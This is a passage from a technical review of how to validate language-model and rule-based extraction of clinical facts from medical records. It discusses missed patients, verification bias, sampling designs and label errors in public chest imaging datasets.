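For models reading recent notes, the share of facts found fell by 16 percentage points when the evidence lay more than 180,000 tokens back (a token is a word or part of one), because older notes often no longer fit in the input. Models using retrieval showed no significant drop. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found that models were better at recognizing when information was absent if they used retrieval, and better at answering questions about change over time if they read the full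 notes.

The 78% probably understates what the models can do, since an answer can be correct without matching the reference. Physicians approved alternative answers to a sample of the questions, and when the researchers scored each response against whichever answer it matched best, the average share of facts found rose by 12 percentage points, though the models still left facts out.

An agent, a model that plans its own searches and repeats them when the results look incomplete, may do better. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) tested one on 469 questions about 100 patients in Munich with multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. The agent matched the experts' answers on 79.6% of the questions, compared with 75.4% for repeated retrieval and 75.8% for giving the model as much of the record as fit in its input. Most of the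 gain that the researchers could trace came from written instructions on how to approach each type of question. But the agent in the Stanford test, which searched by keyword, did no better than ordinary retrieval.

Accuracy depended more on the difficulty of the question than on the method. The Munich agent correctly answered 86% of questions that needed a single lookup, 80% of those that needed several sources over time, and 65% of those that required applying medical criteria across many documents. Cohort inclusion criteria often resemble the last group.

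### Rare conditions and dates

Klusty and colleagues tested their system on 100 patients whose billing codes indicated a spinal cord injury caused by an accident. Experts read the records and noted whether each patient had had any of five conditions, and when. The system used QwQ-32B, a downloadable model from Alibaba, for extraction. The last column of the table shows how many of the years given by the model matched the experts' year.

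| Condition | True cases | Cases found | False positives | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Matching years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord injury | 61 | 53 | 10 | 82% | 39% | 35 of 62 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 19 | 15 | 3 | 93% | 81% | 0 of 14 |
| Heart attack | 9 | 7 | 3 | 95% | 91% | 2 of 10 |
| Stroke | 6 | 3 | 11 | 86% | 94% | 2 of 13 |
| Transient ischemic attack (a brief stroke-like episode) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 97% | 98% | 0 of 5 |

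The model handled spinal cord injury best, even though its accuracy was lowest for that condition. It missed half of the true stroke cases, and according to the experts, 11 of the 14 patients it flagged for stroke had not had one. The counts for the rarer conditions are so small that reclassifying a few patients would change the percentages a lot.

The model was much less accurate on dates. Klusty and colleagues attribute missing dates to vague wording. When a note placed an injury "about a decade ago", the experts recorded an approximate year, while the model returned none. But only ten of the date errors were omissions like this. In 65 others, the model gave a year where the experts had a different one or none. Some of these errors involved patients who, according to the experts, never had the condition. The rest may have occurred because it is hard to find the earliest date of an illness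 in notes that mostly mention it in passing, years later.

The Essen team found the same weakness in a much more accurate system. Its agent filled in 74 fields for each of 99 lymphoma patients, and physicians checked every value against the hospital's records. They accepted over 98% of the yes/no answers, categories and numbers, but only 84% of the dates and 80% of the tables, such as the timeline of a patient's treatments. Dates made up only 8% of the fields but about two thirds of the 92 values that the agent wrongly left empty. The agent did worst on the date of death or last follow-up, which survival studies depend on, and got it right for 55 of the 99 patients.

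These acceptance rates may be somewhat inflated. A physician had refined the field definitions using some of the same patients, and only one reviewer, who could see the agent's answer, checked each value.

### Documents that the hospital does not have

An extractor cannot find a diagnosis recorded only at another hospital. Toh, Kongkamol and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Application of Deep Learning Models for Case Finding*, measured the effect of this limitation at the largest referral hospital in southern Thailand. They trained neural networks to pick out cancer patients from 675,933 pathology reports and compared the results with the hospital's cancer registry, which trained staff maintain. The networks were task-specific classifiers, not large language models.

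The researchers then reviewed 100 randomly chosen patients on whom the best classifier and the registry disagreed:

- In 45 cases, the patient had come from another hospital and the report that established the cancer was not in the local system. Often only harmless follow-up results were.
- In 41 cases, the classifier had wrongly flagged a benign report, usually because it contained cancer terms or hedged wording.
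- In nine cases, the classifier had missed a patient whose reports were available. These were borderline diseases that the registry counts, such as benign brain tumors.
- In five cases, the classifier was right and the registry had missed the cancer.

Of the 54 patients that the classifier appeared to miss, 45 could not have been found by reading the local pathology reports better, so a language model given the same reports could not have found them either. Other documents, such as a referral letter, might have identified them, but the classifier read only pathology reports. The proportions describe disagreements at one referral hospital, not all its patients. A hospital that diagnoses most of its own patients would probably have fewer missing reports.

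Missing reports also affected which training data worked best. Classifiers trained only on the reports that registry staff had marked as proof of cancer recognized such reports almost perfectly, but were worse at identifying patients with cancer. Given one patient with cancer and one without, they ranked the patient with cancer higher about 93% of the time, compared with 98% for the best classifiers trained on all of a cancer patient's reports. The classifiers trained on all reports had learned to recognize indirect evidence, such as a biopsy of a metastasis, which is often all that the hospital has on a referred patient.

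### When the people disagree

Mistakes in the reference standard distort every score. If an extractor is right with probability *a*, the labels are right with probability *r*, and their errors on a yes/no question are independent, the measured accuracy is

*ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*).

With labels that are 95% correct, a perfect extractor scores 95% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. Label errors can also raise the score, because if the extractor and the human reader both rely on the same outdated sentence in a copied note, their shared mistake counts as correct.

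Experts often disagree when extracting data from whole patient records. In the Munich study, two oncologists answered each question independently and agreed on 65%. Most of the disagreements that a senior colleague resolved were trivial or about wording, and only 12 were clinically significant. At Mount Sinai, pairs of reviewers agreed on 70% of values.

Routinely collected data are no more reliable as a reference standard. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* compared a model's output with a radiation oncology department's existing data. The two matched in 84% of cases, but a manual review found that about 7.5% of the department's values were wrong.

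Some apparent model errors are errors in the labels. Klusty and colleagues had experts recheck several of the model's "false positives" and confirmed that the patients had the condition. They do not say how many, so the 11 false positives for stroke may include real strokes. In Munich, the senior hematologist reviewed 115 answers that differed from the reference. The agent was right and the reference wrong in 11, and both answers were defensible in another 39.

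*Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) tested 22 models on 2,416 reports of procedures on the blood vessels of the brain and neck. After experts rechecked only the cases with conflicting answers, the best model beat staff without clinical training on seven of eight variables and did about as well as junior medical students. This method favors the model, because an answer first scored as wrong can be rescored as correct, but never the reverse. A fairer check would also include a random sample of the cases on which everyone agreed.

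Researchers often use agreement between people as the benchmark for a model. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, compared 15 downloadable models with human readers on single pathology and radiology reports in Dutch, English and Czech. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model scored 0.76 on English reports about soft-tissue tumors, where the human readers' agreement was 0.73. The best model's score was 0.70 on Dutch reports about the same kind of tumor, compared with 0.68 for the readers, and 0.76 on Czech reports about sarcomas, compared with 0.78. The language seemed to matter less than how clearly the team had defined each variable. Models with 4 to 40 billion parameters averaged 0.77, close to the 0.78 average for those with over 150 billion, but the smallest models averaged 0.57.

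A model can match two readers' rate of agreement more easily than it can match either reader's accuracy. If two readers are each right 90% of the time and err independently on a yes/no question, they agree only 82% of the time. A model that is right 82% of the time would match that figure while making almost twice as many errors as either reader. In the study by Spaanderman and colleagues, the human score measures agreement between readers, while the model's score measures its agreement with their consensus answer, so equal scores would not show that the model is as accurate as the readers.

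Scores also varied widely between variables, which the averages don't show. The best model scored 0.92 on whether a melanoma had spread to the first lymph node in its path, while the readers' agreement was 0.60. On dead tissue in sarcomas, the model scored 0.62 and the readers' agreement was 0.88. Readers found the sarcoma question easy, so the model's errors there were probably misreadings rather than differences of opinion.

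The Munich agent made errors on 12% of the questions, and the oncologists had disagreed on 14%. But 58% of the agent's errors were clinically significant, compared with 19% of the oncologists' disagreements.

### Invented values

Recent systems rarely supply a fact that has no basis in the record. The Essen physicians found no such value among the 7,326 fields they checked. Sivaraman and colleagues saw none in their seven projects, though they did not check systematically. In a sample of answers from the Stanford test, 99.2% of the stated facts were faithful to the record. At Mount Sinai, the extractor returned a value where the reference had none in 13 of 1,063 cases (1.2%), but the clinician who made the reference may have overlooked some of those values.

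Older and smaller models did far worse at writing summaries. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found invented details in 23% to 25% of summaries of stroke procedures, most often the wrong side of the body or the wrong blood vessel. Such a mistake in a structured field would put a patient in the wrong group.

The Essen and Mount Sinai systems had to cite or quote a passage for every value, which may be one reason for their low rates. Neither team ran the same model without this requirement, so its effect is unknown. Comparing these systems with the stroke summaries does not isolate the effect, because the models and the task were different.

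A quotation makes an invented value easier to catch, since software can check whether the passage exists, but it is much weaker evidence that the value is right. Moll and colleagues checked the sources cited in 96 of their agent's answers. The documents the agent retrieved fully supported every answer that matched the experts', but they also fully supported at least half of those that differed. A quoted passage can be real and still describe the wrong biopsy or an earlier relapse. In Essen, where no value was invented, the physicians still corrected 161 of the 4,440 values the agent returned.

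Quotations do not help reviewers find values that the extractor missed. On its own, the Mount Sinai extractor had an average sensitivity of 59% across 12 variables. It never returned a value for three of them, although the records contained some, and its average for the other nine was 79%. The review screen showed clinicians the extracted values with their source passages, but did not indicate when the extractor had missed a value.

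## Sampling studies that count missed patients

Research teams usually check the patients an extractor flagged but rarely check the much larger group it rejected, so they don't know how many patients they have missed. They can estimate this number by reviewing a random sample of the rejected records, but the estimate is rough because a few hundred charts may contain only a handful of missed patients.

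### Why missed patients stay out of sight

The flagged group is small, and the team has to work with those patients anyway. *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions* describes a typical check. In a study of bipolar disorder with about 50,000 patients, researchers reviewed roughly 200 charts and reported the positive predictive value. Such a review shows how many people were wrongly included in the cohort, but not how many patients with bipolar disorder were missed.

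Some teams also review a few of the patients the extractor rejected, but then calculate sensitivity from the reviewed charts alone. This causes partial verification bias, because the reviewed patients don't represent the whole group. The team reviews a larger share of flagged patients than of rejected ones, so the calculation leaves out most of the missed patients and overestimates sensitivity.

Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, give an invented example. An algorithm flags 100 of 1,100 patients. The team reviews 50 flagged charts and finds 49 true cases, and reviews 50 unflagged charts and finds three. In these charts alone, the algorithm found 49 of 52 cases, a sensitivity of 94%. But the 50 unflagged charts represent 1,000 patients, so the three misses imply about 60 missed cases in total.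 The 50 flagged charts represent 100 patients, so the 49 true cases imply 98. The corrected sensitivity is 98 out of 158, or 62%.

The bias grows as the disease gets rarer. It has long affected studies of medical tests, where doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients whose first test was positive. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 such studies in major journals, of which 54% had verification bias.

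### Scaling up from a random sample

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, describe a simple design that avoids the bias:

1. Review the chart of every flagged patient and count the true cases, *a*.
2. Draw a random sample of *m* patients from the *N* that the extractor rejected, review their charts, and count the missed cases, *c*.
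3. Multiply *c* by *N*/*m* to estimate how many cases the extractor missed in total.
4. Calculate sensitivity as *a* ÷ (*a* + *c* × *N*/*m*).

The sample has to be random. If the team picks charts because they look suspicious or are easy to get, it can't know how many other patients each chart represents. The method also assumes that the reviewers are always right, but experts often disagree when they review whole records.

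Tang and colleagues tested the sampling design on RECUR, an algorithm that predicts whether a patient's breast cancer has come back. RECUR uses only coded data, such as codes for secondary tumors, chemotherapy and hospice care. The design works equally well for text extraction because it requires only the extractor's final "yes" or "no" for each patient.

Reviewers read the charts of all 3,336 eligible patients in Duke University's health system, so the researchers could compare estimates from samples with the true figures. For 2,503 of the patients, the charts showed whether the cancer had returned within three years of diagnosis. The published rates imply these counts:

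| | Cancer returned | Cancer did not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECUR flagged | 68 | 68 | 136 |
| RECUR did not flag | 40 | 2,327 | 2,367 |
| Total | 108 | 2,395 | 2,503 |

RECUR was right about 95.7% of the patients but found only 68 of the 108 recurrences, a sensitivity of 63%. It made 108 errors (68 false positives and 40 false negatives), as many as a program that always answered "no" would have made. The researchers had set its cutoff to maximize accuracy, not sensitivity.

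In an earlier test in another health system, RECUR had a sensitivity of 75% and a positive predictive value of 87% at the same cutoff, compared with a positive predictive value of 50% at Duke. The two tests aren't strictly comparable because they followed patients for different lengths of time. Still, a Duke team that relied on the published figures would have expected a much better cohort than it got.

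Suppose the team had reviewed only the 136 flagged patients and a random 125 of the 2,367 others. Each missed patient in the sample would represent about 19 patients (2,367 ÷ 125). On average, a sample of this size contains about two of the 40 missed patients. If it contains exactly two, the estimates are 38 missed patients and a sensitivity of 64%, both close to the true values. If it contains one, the estimated sensitivity is 78%, and if it contains four, 47%.

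Tang and colleagues drew 500 such samples, and most of the estimates of the share of recurrences that RECUR found fell between 45% and 87%. Depending on the sample, the team could have concluded that RECUR missed 13% of the recurrences or 55% of them.

Ignoring the sampling design would be worse. With two missed patients in the sample, counting only the reviewed charts would give RECUR a sensitivity of 97% (68 of 70 recurrences). On average across 162 simulated scenarios, this mistake overstated sensitivity by 13 percentage points and understated specificity by 38. The overstatement was smaller than in the Duke example partly because the simulated algorithms had a true sensitivity of 80% or 90%, which left less room for overstatement. Scaling up the misses reduced the average bias in sensitivity to about half a percentage point.

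### How many negatives to review

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many missed patients the sample contains. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes a hypothetical cancer screening study of 500 people, in which doctors biopsy 40 of the 400 whose scan looked normal. If two of the 40 have cancer, the corrected sensitivity of the scan is 77%. If only one does, it is 87%. The paper also rechecks a published study of a cervical cancer test that had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

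At Duke, estimating three-year sensitivity to within about ten percentage points would take roughly 800 chart reviews, a third of all the negatives, according to the variance formula that Tang and colleagues use. A team that must plan before reviewing any charts can use the algorithm's predicted probabilities to guess how many patients the algorithm missed. If the extractor returns only "yes" or "no", the team would need a small pilot review first.

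Rarer findings require far more work. In the hypothetical archive of 100,000 reports from the first section, the extractor missed 200 of 2,000 true cases. Those 200 are among the 96,240 reports it labeled negative. A random sample of 500 of these reports would contain about one missed case on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none.

A team that finds no errors in a random sample can still calculate an upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* records contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about e^(−*np*). This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

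For 500 records without an error, the upper limit is 0.6%. That sounds reassuring, but 0.6% of 96,240 is about 577 missed reports, so the extractor's sensitivity could be as low as 76%. To show that sensitivity is at least *s* when the sample contains no misses, the team needs a sample of about

*m* = 3*Ns* ÷ [*a*(1 − *s*)].

For a sensitivity of at least 95% in this archive, that means reading about 3,050 negative reports without finding a single missed case.

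Several methods can reduce the work, though not always by much:

- **Reviewing more charts where misses are likely.** Tang and colleagues tried a first random sample followed by extra reviews in the risk groups where it suggested that misses were more common. In simulations where misses were strongly concentrated, this narrowed the confidence intervals by only about 4%, and at Duke it gave no consistent benefit. According to Tang and colleagues, Hahn, Schneeweiss and Wang (2025), in *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation*, also found that plain random sampling often did about as well.
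- **Stopping early.** Wang, Hahn and colleagues reviewed charts in waves and fixed in advance how precise the estimates had to be before they could stop. They used this process to test an algorithm that identifies intentional self-harm from insurance claims.
- **Reading the uncertain cases.** *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence* examined 39 recurrences that a language model had missed. The model had labeled 22 of them as suspected, so a reviewer who read every suspected case would have found more than half of the missed ones.

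The third method finds more patients, but it can't replace a random sample of the firm negatives. In the lung cancer study, the firm negatives contained the other 17 missed recurrences.

Researchers can also look for missed patients in a second source of data. *Analytic Choices Shape Genomic Risk Estimates from Electronic Health Records* compared a record-based algorithm for coronary heart disease with self-reports from 11,336 people. The two sources agreed for 96.2% of people, mostly because neither indicated the disease. Of the 689 people that at least one source identified as having it, only 37.2% were identified by both.

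The algorithm did not identify a heart attack in 69 of the 178 people who said they had been hospitalized for one. Some of the 69 may have misremembered or misunderstood their diagnosis, so 69 of 178 isn't a true miss rate. The comparison also omits patients who are absent from both sources.

### Two audits of extracted text

Jo, Park and Sim (2026), in *Automated Extraction of Postoperative Cancer Recurrence and Metastasis From Computed Tomography*, checked negatives at two stages of their pipeline. They used 288,076 CT reports on cancer patients who had surgery at a hospital in Seoul. The software first searched for the word stems "recur" and "metas" and treated any report without them as negative. It then grouped the remaining reports by their wording and set aside those that looked clearly negative as negative training examples.

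To test the first stage, the keyword search, Jo and colleagues read 300 randomly chosen reports that contained neither keyword and found no definite recurrence or metastasis. The upper limit of their two-sided confidence interval was 1.22%, which would allow up to 1,220 missed reports for every 100,000 that the search excluded. That is about a fifth as many as the 5,719 reports that the final model marked as positive for recurrence. Two or three of the 300 reports contained phrases such as "viable tumor", which can describe living cancer without using either keyword. The researchers counted these as ambiguous, not as misses.

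At the second stage, a radiologist read all the reports that had passed the keyword search but the software had classified as negative. For metastasis, 19 of 953 were in fact positive (2.0%) and another four were uncertain. For recurrence, one of 486 was positive. The keyword search could not have caused these errors, because every report contained a keyword.

Jo and colleagues consider the set-aside reports a reliable approximation of true negatives. The approximation may be good enough for training, but a 2% error rate among negatives does not guarantee high sensitivity. At Duke, only 1.7% of the patients whom RECUR rejected had a recurrence, but these missed patients accounted for 37% of all recurrences.

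The final model's accuracy of 97.3% for recurrence also doesn't measure its sensitivity across the whole archive. Clinicians tested it on 300 reports, 100 for each possible answer (positive, negative and uncertain), but the model marked 96.6% of the archive as negative. To estimate that sensitivity, the researchers would have to weight the negative reports much more heavily.

In the second audit, Fink and colleagues found no errors in 400 fields that their rules had accepted from template-based embolism reports. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.75%. If that limit held for all of the roughly 40,000 accepted fields, up to 300 could be wrong without anyone noticing.

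The audit was also easier to pass than a random check of missed emboli would have been. It included fields only from reports in which the rules had accepted every value, so it left out reports with the kind of edits that caused most rule failures. The researchers first compared each field with a radiologist's label and opened the report only if the two differed, which happened once. The audit would not have caught an error if the rules and the radiologist had made the same one.

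The 400 sampled values covered all 14 fields in the template, including image quality. If they were spread evenly across the fields, only about 29 recorded whether the patient had an embolism. With no errors in 29 values, the upper limit on the error rate is about 10%.

### Who is missed

An extractor with a high overall sensitivity can still miss many patients in a particular group, which the cohort then underrepresents.

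In these studies, error rates differ most clearly by age. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) examined the CheXpert labeler, the older rule-based tool, on reports from a large public dataset. A radiologist read 1,200 reports that the labeler had marked "No Finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnic group, and found that only 64.1% were normal. The error rate did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but was highest in patients over 80 and lowest in those aged 18 to 40.

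This does not prove that the labeler misses a larger share of the abnormalities in older people. Suppose an extractor finds 90% of abnormal reports in every age group and never marks a normal report as abnormal. If half of the young patients' reports are abnormal, 9% of the reports it marks as normal will actually be abnormal. If 80% of the older patients' reports are abnormal, that figure will be 29%, even though the extractor's sensitivity is the same. In either case, if a study used the patients marked as normal as healthy controls, a larger share of the older controls would have a disease.

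Gondara, Simkin and colleagues (2024), in *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models*, combined two trained language models to decide which pathology reports belong in British Columbia's cancer registry, and measured their combined sensitivity. It was 98% for both White and non-White patients, 98% for women and 97% for men.

These results are encouraging, but the registry does not record ethnicity, so the researchers used software that guesses it from a person's name. They also put all non-White patients, 11% of the test records, into one group, which could hide differences within it. The test included only reports that an older rule-based filter had already flagged as cancer. The researchers say this filter misses less than 1% of reportable tumors, but the test could not show whether those misses were spread evenly across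 patient groups.

Smaller language models may be less consistent across demographic groups. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* tested extraction of symptoms from clinical notes. Llama 3.3 70B had a positive predictive value of 95% for both men and women. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B had an F1 score of 0.89 for Black patients and 0.83 for Asian patients, but some of the groups were tiny, so this difference could be due to chance. A second dataset included only one Asian and two Black participants.

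A model can miss patients from particular facilities because staff use local names and abbreviations. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* describes a language model that missed only two long-term care residents at the University of Maryland Medical System. It failed to recognize an acronym for a type of facility in one note and the informal name of a particular home in the other. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a model could repeatedly miss residents of the same home if staff always use its nickname. Models can also miss patients who were diagnosed at another hospital, as in the Thai cancer study by Toh and colleagues.

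Early or unconfirmed disease is probably easier to miss than advanced disease. Six of the 39 missed lung cancer recurrences involved suspicious scans that no doctor had yet followed up, which the model's instructions excluded. RECUR may have a similar problem because several of its seven predictors are treatments or hospice care. A patient whose cancer returns but who declines treatment will have fewer of the codes RECUR uses.

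Language barriers could also have an effect if clinicians write less detailed histories for patients who need an interpreter. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* lists preferred language among the characteristics that future tests should cover, along with disability, poverty and living in a care home. The researchers could not compare any such groups because the hospital data controllers did not let them link documents to patients.

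Even with linked data, an ordinary random sample is usually too small to compare groups. About 24% of the Duke patients were Black, so a sample of 125 negatives would include about 30 Black patients. At the average miss rate, the expected number of missed recurrences in those 30 charts is 0.5. To compare groups, a team has to draw a separate sample of negatives from each group, large enough to contain several missed patients, and multiply the number of missed patients in each sample by that group's *N*/*m*.

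## Audits of imaging datasets labelled from reports

An extraction error does more damage in a public imaging dataset than in one team's cohort, because it reaches every team that downloads the data. Most large public datasets pair X-rays or CT scans with labels that software extracted from the reports, because having radiologists label hundreds of thousands of images would be too expensive.

A team trains an image model by adjusting it until its output for each scan matches the label, so the model learns a wrong answer from a wrong label. The team often tests the model on scans held back from the same dataset. The labels on those scans contain the same kinds of error, so a model that has learned to reproduce the errors still scores well.

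ChestX-ray14, released in 2017, contains 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health. Its extractor searched the reports for keywords and negations, at first for eight findings and later for 14. For CheXpert, Irvin and colleagues labeled X-rays of 65,240 Stanford patients with the grammar-based rules described in the first section. MIMIC-CXR, with 377,110 X-rays from a Boston hospital, got its labels from the same rules (Abdullah and Kim, 2025, *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*). Any phrase those rules misclassify can therefore produce wrong labels in both datasets.

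### Fifty images per label

Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, audited ChestX-ray14 in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019; published in *Academic Radiology* in 2020), checking whether the finding was visible in about 50 random images for each label. One rule accepted anything that could plausibly be the finding, and a second was closer to normal clinical practice. The table compares the results with the positive predictive values that the dataset's creators had published for their extractor, which they had measured on a different collection.

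| Label | Creators' figure | Visible, permissive rule | Visible, clinical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Nodule | 96% | 76% | 64% |
| Pleural effusion | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| No finding | 87% | 76% | 62% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Fibrosis | none | 46% | 26% |
| Emphysema | none | 14% | 10% |

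The emphysema labels were unreliable because the term can refer to two conditions. Pulmonary emphysema is a lung disease, while subcutaneous emphysema is air trapped under the skin, often after an injury or operation. The extractor did not distinguish them, and 86% of the images labeled "emphysema" showed the subcutaneous kind.

Pneumothorax has the best figure under the clinical rule, but about 80% of the images with this label showed a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. In many of them the lung had already re-expanded. The label was correct for the patient, but a model could score well by recognizing drains. It would then miss untreated patients, who most need detection. Only about ten of the images had no drain, and 60% of those showed a pneumothorax.

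The audit measured only positive predictive value. Oakden-Rayner noticed many hernias that had no label but did not count them. One reader made all the judgments from images with far fewer shades of gray than the originals, so some of the apparent label errors may be the reader's mistakes.

Many of the images are near-duplicates. Patients with more than one X-ray account for 84% of the dataset, and some were in intensive care with a new X-ray every day. An extraction error on a phrase that radiologists repeat from day to day can mislabel the whole series.

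### A misread report or an incomplete one

An image label can be wrong because the extractor misread the report or because the report doesn't match what is visible on the image. The audit of ChestX-ray14 includes both kinds of error. The emphysema errors came from misread reports. Oakden-Rayner suspected that many of the others came from mismatches between report and image, since the dataset creators' own test had found that the labels matched the reports well. Outside researchers could not check this because the reports are not public.

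Because the reports for CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are available, Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, could try to distinguish label-extraction errors from disagreements between report and image. Two radiologists reviewed 120 images from each dataset, 20 for each of six labels. One agreed with 52% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and the other with 59%, and both agreed with about half of the CheXpert labels. The researchers then read the reports for all images where at least one radiologist had rejected the label. For CheXpert, 64 of 70 reports supported the radiologist, five supported the label and one supported neither. The MIMIC-CXR results were similar, although the published counts add up to 74 for 71 images.

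Most of the disputed labels in this sample came from misread reports. One X-ray was labelled "pneumonia" although its report read "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

An agreement rate of half still underestimates the datasets' accuracy. Rafferty and Rajan treated the datasets' "lung lesion" label as "lung cancer", so a radiologist who saw a harmless nodule would reject "lung cancer", a label the dataset had never assigned. Without that category, agreement ranges from 52% to 65%. The two radiologists also contradicted each other on about a fifth of the images. Because each label contributed 20 images, rare and error-prone labels counted as much as common ones.

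Abdullah and Kim tested the same CheXpert rules on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports that radiologists had labeled by hand and found an average F1 score of 0.89. That average includes negative and uncertain labels as well as positive ones, so an extractor can score well and still be wrong about many of the images it marks as pneumonia.

### CT-RATE: one label out of 18

CT-RATE is a large public dataset of chest CT scans with report-derived labels for 18 findings. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 label the reports again. They told the model to use only the findings and impression sections, to count possible findings as present, and to count anything unmentioned as absent. The model produced 439,812 labels for 24,434 reports, and 96.4% of them matched the existing labels.

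Some of that agreement is due to chance, because most findings are absent from most reports and two careless labelers would often both answer "no". Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Across all labels, κ was 0.884. For lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), the labels agreed in 79.4% of reports but κ was only 0.309, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement. This finding accounts for roughly 5,000 of the 15,800 disagreements in the dataset, almost a third.

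The disagreements seem to come mainly from an unclear distinction between nodes that the radiologist mentions and nodes that are enlarged. Everyone has lymph nodes, and CT reports often describe small ones a few millimeters across. In some disagreements, the existing label counted such a mention as lymphadenopathy and GPT-5.4 did not. Other reports gave a node's size without stating whether it was abnormal, so the extractor needed a threshold that the label's definition did not supply. Negations and the abbreviation "LAP" also caused disagreements. A researcher who used the existing labels to find patients whose lung cancer might have spread would have included people with normal nodes.

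Radiologists then reviewed a sample of the disagreements against the report text. On lymphadenopathy they sided with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 cases. On the other 17 findings they sided with it in 72 of 97 and with the existing label in 25. (These totals leave out four cases in which they accepted both labels.)

These verdicts are not a measure of the dataset's error rate. The sample excluded about 424,000 existing labels that matched GPT-5.4's, though matching labels can both be wrong. If 1% of them were wrong, the dataset would contain over 4,000 errors that a review of disagreements could not find. The sample also contained equal numbers of disagreements in each direction, regardless of how common each was in the dataset.

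To estimate overall accuracy, Yamagishi and colleagues had radiologists label 100 randomly chosen reports for all 18 findings. Against the radiologists' labels, the existing labels had an average F1 score of 0.938, GPT-5.4 had 0.951, and a majority vote of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 had 0.960. GPT-5.4 was judged correct in about three quarters of the general disagreements, but disagreements were so rare that its labels were only slightly better overall than the existing ones. A sample of 100 reports contains few cases of the rarer findings, so the ranking of the three is uncertain.

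Agreement among language models has the same limitation as agreement between GPT-5.4 and the old labels. *Med-AR* (2026) describes new labels for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert on which several models agreed with an average κ of about 0.83. There were no expert labels to compare them with, so the paper presents the new labels as weak supervision for training, not as established facts about the images.

A Microsoft content filter blocked 12 of 24,446 CT-RATE reports from reaching GPT-5.4. An accuracy score doesn't reflect this loss because it covers only the reports that the model read. The loss is negligible here, but the filter blocks reports based on their content, so the excluded patients may have something in common. If it blocks descriptions of violence or self-harm, for instance, a study of injuries could lose a much larger share of its reports.

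### What the report leaves out and what it adds

Hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, had the highest agreement of the 18 CT-RATE findings, at 99.6%. But when Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *GreenRFM*, had Chinese radiologists reread 554 CT-RATE scans labelled as showing one, only 188 (33.9%) had a hernia worth reporting by their local standards. Since the text was extracted almost without error, better extraction can't resolve this gap, which probably arose because the radiologists who wrote the reports and those who reread the scans differed on how small a hernia is worth reporting.

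Labels from reports and images also often differ for chest X-rays. For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists labelled the X-rays of 650 Cambridge patients without seeing the reports, and the reports without seeing the X-rays. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. Across 12 findings, 469 of the 794 positive image labels (59%) were negative in the reports, and 245 of the 618 positive report labels (40%) were negative on the images.

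No software was used to produce these labels, so none of the gap is extraction error. The two radiologists also agreed well about the reports, with κ between 0.80 and 0.94 for the four most common findings. They agreed much less about the images, with κ of 0.67 for pleural effusion and 0.15 for atelectasis. Image labels are therefore also an unreliable reference standard, at least when they come from one or two readers.

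The clearest case is consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. The radiologists agreed almost perfectly on which reports described it (κ of 0.94), but 63% of those cases were not positive on the images. The senior radiologist explained that doctors who write reports know the patient's history, which helps them identify a white patch on the lung. Someone who sees only the image may choose the vaguer label "lung opacity".

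In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) looked for other reasons why image and report labels disagree, using 500 CheXpert studies that radiologists had labeled from both sources. Part of the disagreement came from the labeling instructions. The radiologist reading the reports had to mark only the most specific finding, so when a report described an enlarged heart, they left the broader category "enlarged cardiomediastinum" blank, and the analysis counted a blank as "no". In this category, 223 studies were labeled positive from the image and negative from the report.

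Other differences came from radiologists' reporting habits. In intensive care, radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed. Conversely, a radiologist who has seen yesterday's X-ray may write "decreased pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs) when so little fluid remains that a reader shown only today's image would call it normal.

The labels also depend on which part of the report the extractor reads. Fytas and colleagues labeled the findings and impression sections of MIMIC-CXR reports separately, and the two sets of labels agreed with an average κ of only 0.31 for the four most common findings.

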